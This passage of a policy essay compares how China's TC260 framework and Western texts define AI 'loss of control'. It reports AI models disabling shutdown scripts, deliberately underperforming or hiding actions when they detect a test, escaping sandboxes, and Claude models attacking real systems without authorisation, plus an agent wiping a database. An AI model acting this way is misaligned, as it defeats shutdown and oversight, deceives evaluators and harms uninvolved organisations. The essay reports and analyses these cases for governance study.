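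Principle 1.5 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the same title as the 2025 principle, but TC260 rewrote the text to put agents first. It now asks for action against "prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour" (智能体行为失控等突出风险). The next sentence, on laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, comes word for word from Xi's speech. Human survival no longer appears in this principle, but it does appear in the first one, as something that may justify prompt action. TC260 also promises to study shared rules for "catastrophic risks".

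In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has "already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement. The committee adds that whether the trend's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control deserves "attention and vigilance". In 2025 it had imagined a sudden leap without saying where it might come from, whereas it now names a process and says it has begun. The preface does not include the ban on AI improving itself without human approval that scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had wanted.

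The largest change is in clause 2.1.1(d), "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The 2024 text already mentioned acquiring outside resources, alongside self-awareness and seeking power. The 2026 clause gives a more ordinary cause, the pursuit of an assigned goal, and does not mention self-awareness.

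A box beside the clause gives three kinds of example, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result. Models also broke out of their test environments and into real systems to get higher scores. TC260 names no company or model. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British testing sandbox in August, so the description doesn't apply only to American systems.

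The committee placed this clause among the inherent risks, under model safety, which corrects the weakness in Framework 1.0's classification. The clause also covers deception, the only Beijing red line with no match at all in 2024.

Clause 2.2.3(c) covers attacks that nobody ordered. TC260 writes that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a computer system by itself and then carry out the attack, in severe cases causing large incidents without warning. In 2024 the committee had treated cyberattacks as something people do with AI. It now thinks that weak restrictions on behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate live monitoring can let a model's faulty reasoning turn directly into real operations. TC260 lists these attacks among the application risks, but puts the break-ins in the earlier box, which are much the same behaviour, in a different class.

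| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of risk | Application | Derivative | Inherent, application and derivative |
| What starts it | Fast technical progress | A sudden leap in intelligence | Mostly, a model or agent pursuing its task |
| When | In the future | In the future | Partly now, according to industry reports |
| Deceiving testers | Not in the clause | Not in the clause | In the clause on model behaviour |

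In the introduction to the risk chapter, TC260 still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks, saying it "may even" (甚至可能) occur. It also still uses *shikong* in its ordinary sense in a clause on robots, where one machine out of control in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles could set off failures in the others.

The remedies of 2025 are poorly suited to the reported behaviour. One-click control is of little use against a model that disables its shutdown script, and a developer learns little from regular tests of a model that hides its abilities. TC260 seems to recognise this, writing that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI and whether safety evaluations are valid. Its most substantial addition is an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which runs to nine pages in Chinese, compared with five for the other two appendices combined.

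### A benchmark without legal force

Framework 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessors. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products, and thought companies could win users' trust by adopting it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that this arrangement suits the CAC. It says the CAC did not hurry to make new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A broader law may still come. According to The Straits Times, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on one.

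At home, state media presented the new version as a guide to compliance. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report carried by 央广网, stressed grading, shared responsibility and testing, and never used the word *shikong*. Two of the experts it quoted work for bodies that helped draft the framework. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still urgently needed. A year earlier, TC260 had first asked for regular tests of whether models might get out of control.

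Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thought that the English release was "clearly aimed" at Western audiences. The translation is weak evidence of that, because TC260 had issued an English version every year. The television report suggests that Chinese companies hear mainly about the framework's tests and duties, while its warnings about losing control are more useful to diplomats.

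The Party has also given those warnings to domestic readers. In November 2026 its journal *Qiushi* wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing down AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

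### The Foreign Ministry on "threat narratives"

On the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for companies to slow work on the most advanced AI. The reporter added that Amodei saw a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to American national security. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) and stirring up confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, Xinhua reported.

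The question mentioned two threats, one from AI and one from China. Guo's complaint about confrontation fits the second much better, so it was probably not a denial that AI could escape control. The objection was also selective. The Straits Times reported that a day earlier the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned in a government outlet that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

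On 15 September, Guo was asked to say more and to assess the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. He repeated Xi's sentence about timely measures against loss of control almost word for word. According to Xinhua, he cited the previous day's framework as part of China's response and said that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves. He said China wanted the UN to be the main channel. He made a general commitment to prevent malicious use but did not estimate the biological risk.

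Guo did not say in either reply whether China would accept a slower pace. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worried American companies, though he also saw a need for balance. The framework also offers little support for a slowdown, since TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the opening chapter.

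## Comparison with Western definitions

In his glossary entry for Tsinghua CISS, published in December 2025, Li Qiang gave the everyday meaning of *shikong* and then proposed a definition of the term as applied to AI. Western definitions differ from each other about as much as they differ from Li's.

### Li Qiang's proposal

Li defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. An AI translator that garbles a contract meets this definition, and so does a trading system that does exactly what its owners want but too fast for anyone to check. The definition is much broader than the official clause on self-aware machines in Framework 2.0, which Li used as a reference point, because it does not require self-awareness, a struggle for power, or a minimum level of harm.

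The entry also lists two narrower uses of *shikong*. A 2025 white paper on agent safety uses "behavioural loss of control" to mean that an agent leaves its preset course and causes unpredictable physical effects, for example because its objective was badly specified. TC260 uses the term in a phrase about weapons knowledge.

Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that international courts use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. Under Li's proposal, a company that trains an agent, pays for its computing and sets its tasks would have overall control of it, but effective control only of the steps the company had ordered.

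The analogy could help a court decide who should pay for damage, because it explains how a developer might be liable for something it never told its agent to do. It is much less useful for measuring danger. Agents choose most of their own steps, so nearly all their ordinary work would count as out of control under the "effective control" test. A company could pass the "overall control" test with an agent it was unable to shut down, because that test depends on what the state did for the group, not on whether the group would stop if told to.

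### The main Western wordings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a scientific review without legal force, has the strictest of the widely used definitions. It defines loss of control as a scenario in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes such scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of current AI systems. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

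The previous edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The new wording makes clear that a system can be out of control even if people could recover it at enormous expense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the definition as covering only catastrophic or existential cases. That seems to conflict with the International Report's statement that the scenarios vary in severity. For example, a program that had copied itself into thousands of company networks might be extremely costly to remove even if it did little damage.

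The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, defines loss of control much more broadly, as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include misalignment (a model's goals conflicting with what people intend), deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The harm need not be permanent, since difficulty of reversal is only one of six "contributing characteristics" of the serious risks the code covers.

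California's law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, does not define loss of control. It uses the phrase for one type of incident that developers must report: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A separate definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

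Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, tried to bring order to these differences. They work at Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. From these they derived three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
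- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Losses of about $1.4 billion separate deviation from the bounded grade. The researchers took this threshold from a 2011 American risk assessment, which set $1 billion as the level at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national event, and adjusted it for inflation. They meant to rate each scenario by its severity and by how hard it would be to stop, but they used the same cost estimate for both, a weakness they partly acknowledge. Their graph therefore cannot show a severe but brief disaster, or a minor harm that nobody can undo.

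| | Tsinghua CISS | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | Any AI system | General-purpose AI systems | A highly capable general-purpose model | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | An advanced AI system |
| Whose control | People's | Anyone's | Humans' | The developer's or user's | People's |
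| Cause | Not specified | Mainly misalignment; possibly human instructions | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and others | Not specified | Misalignment or another malfunction |
| Must it be irreversible? | No | Nearly: recovery is extremely costly or impossible | No | No | Only in the strict grade |
| Harm that counts | No minimum | No figure | No figure, but a significant effect on the EU market | Any death or injury for a reportable loss of control | Any; the bounded grade starts at $1.4 billion |
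| Possible test | Compare behaviour with intentions; try to intervene | Test for the separate abilities needed | Try to direct, change and stop the model | Check for injuries after an incident | Estimate the cost |

The International Report's definition is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely create a system that cannot be brought back under control. Researchers instead test systems for separate abilities, such as deceiving people, evading oversight and copying themselves. The Singapore Consensus therefore describes current evidence as being about "specific component capabilities", not full loss of control.

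The EU code has the most developed testing rules. Companies that sign it agree to use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. However, each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

### How much harm counts

TC260's framework has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) suggests that an AI catastrophe would mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The researchers chose this level to match both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters. It is their own figure, not a Chinese rule, but it shows that Chinese officials could adopt a threshold from their existing emergency system.

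China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. This is plausible, but the same list includes network data security, so the planners may have been thinking of large data leaks rather than loss of control over AI. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, set four levels of severity and cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models.

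### The test cases of 2026

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but by mistake they did. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it later searched its records. It discovered one January incident in August.

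Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they were reckless and tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from the same point.

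These incidents count as loss of control under Li's definition, since nobody intended the models to attack real organisations. It is less clear whether they also meet his condition about oversight. Nobody intervened during the attacks, but that may have been because nobody was watching rather than because intervention would have failed. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

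Under the EU code the answer is arguable and depends on the word "reliably". Stix and colleagues think the code's wording could already cover a model that cheats on a test, because its user cannot reliably direct it to do the task properly. On that reading, a model that attacks the wrong company certainly qualifies. One could blame the instructions, which did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. But Claude Mythos 5 continued as the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable, so it is difficult to say that its user could reliably direct it.

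The code's reporting rules partly avoid the problem because they list cyberattacks among serious security breaches. A company must report such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not anyone calls the event a loss of control.

The incidents don't meet the International Report's definition. Anthropic reported no difficulty in ending the runs, and the models did not try to prevent it. In February, the Report stated that current systems fell short partly because agents could not yet work by themselves for long enough. However, that reason is less convincing after attacks that lasted more than a day.

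The incidents also fall outside SB 53's category for loss of control, because Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. The law has another category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The law is this narrow because amendments limited some incident categories to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The incidents are deviations on Apollo's scale, unless the losses prove far greater than reported.

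TC260's answer varies within Framework 3.0. The framework classes such break-ins as behaviour that departs from expectations and lists escape from human control separately, but one of its principles uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for agents' behaviour in general.

The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argued that the real failure was in the test environments and that the OpenAI and Anthropic models had not suddenly become uncontrollable. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. But it also argues that a model should behave well when other protections fail, and these models did not.

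### Is the Chinese concept vaguer?

The Chinese term is broad. Officials have used *shikong* for a faulty warehouse robot, an agent that breaks rules, and the spread of weapons knowledge, and Li's definition would also cover the garbled contract. TC260 also made self-awareness part of its main scenario in 2024 and 2025 without explaining how to recognise it. The International Report avoids this problem by defining the relevant abilities only by a system's observable behaviour, without making assumptions about consciousness.

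But some American and European texts are just as loose. Stix and colleagues quote a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that lists seven alternative signs of loss of control. One is that a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would include a bank's chatbot that helps a customer with a recipe. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the term for cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with "potentially catastrophic" results. An explanatory paragraph in the EU's AI Act, reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". SB 53 does not define loss of control, even though a reporting duty depends on the term.

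The English phrase "loss of control" is also used broadly outside AI. Stix and colleagues found that American regulators use it for skidding cars, exposed personal data and missing radioactive material. TC260's "loss of control" over weapons knowledge resembles the last of these uses, so it is less unusual than it first appears.

Some Chinese work is also quite precise. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with thresholds for dangerous AI, including loss-of-control scenarios. "Yellow lines" are early warnings and "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. That same month Andrew Yao and other scientists signed the Shanghai statement, which describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control". The International Report uses the same language, so Chinese scientists have endorsed the strict concept as well as the loose one.

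The claim of vagueness is stronger for legal duties. SB 53 is binding and requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that companies can use it to show that they comply with binding obligations under the AI Act. TC260's framework describes which behaviour worries the Chinese authorities, but does not specify what a developer must do about a loss of control or by when.

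### Does "control" mean state control?

China's binding rules give some support to this claim. Under the CAC's 2023 measures, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and must show that the models uphold "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues cite other scholars who find that Chinese AI rules emphasise content safety over other risks, and an Asia Society study that describes information control as the government's main concern. "Controllable" can also refer to content. In a passage that Tsinghua CISS quotes from Framework 2.0, safety filters are meant to ensure the "controllability" (可控性) of what a model generates.

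However, that passage uses *kekong*, and the argument is weaker for *shikong*. Li's entry gives several meanings of *shikong*, none of which is forbidden political speech. His definition refers to people (人), and TC260 and Xi Jinping both speak of human control. The behaviour TC260 described in 2026, such as disabling a shutdown script, would alarm a private company as much as a government.

The Chinese response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026, shows both concerns. Regulators restricted it in state-owned firms and government agencies, citing data security. China's national computer emergency team also warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete their emails or important business data. This second warning concerns loss of control by users rather than by the state. Stix and colleagues describe a very similar Western case, in which a coding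 agent wiped a company's database after being explicitly told not to change anything.

The two meanings lead to different conclusions if a criminal group steals a model and the model obeys the group perfectly, because the state has lost control of the model but people have not. This would not be loss of control under the International Report's definition, because somebody is still in charge. SB 53 treats stolen models as a separate kind of incident. Li's definition and the EU code are unclear on this case because neither specifies whose intentions matter. TC260's phrase about weapons knowledge would apply if the group wanted the model's help to build a bomb. In that usage, "control" largely means control by the authorities, but Western governments also try to keep such knowledge from terrorists.

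In the reverse case, a government has complete control of a powerful AI system and uses it against its own citizens. None of the definitions clearly counts this as loss of control if the system does what officials want and they can stop it. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer may well be right that the Communist Party fears for its own power, which would help explain why officials take *shikong* seriously, but this possible motive does not change what the word means in the warnings.
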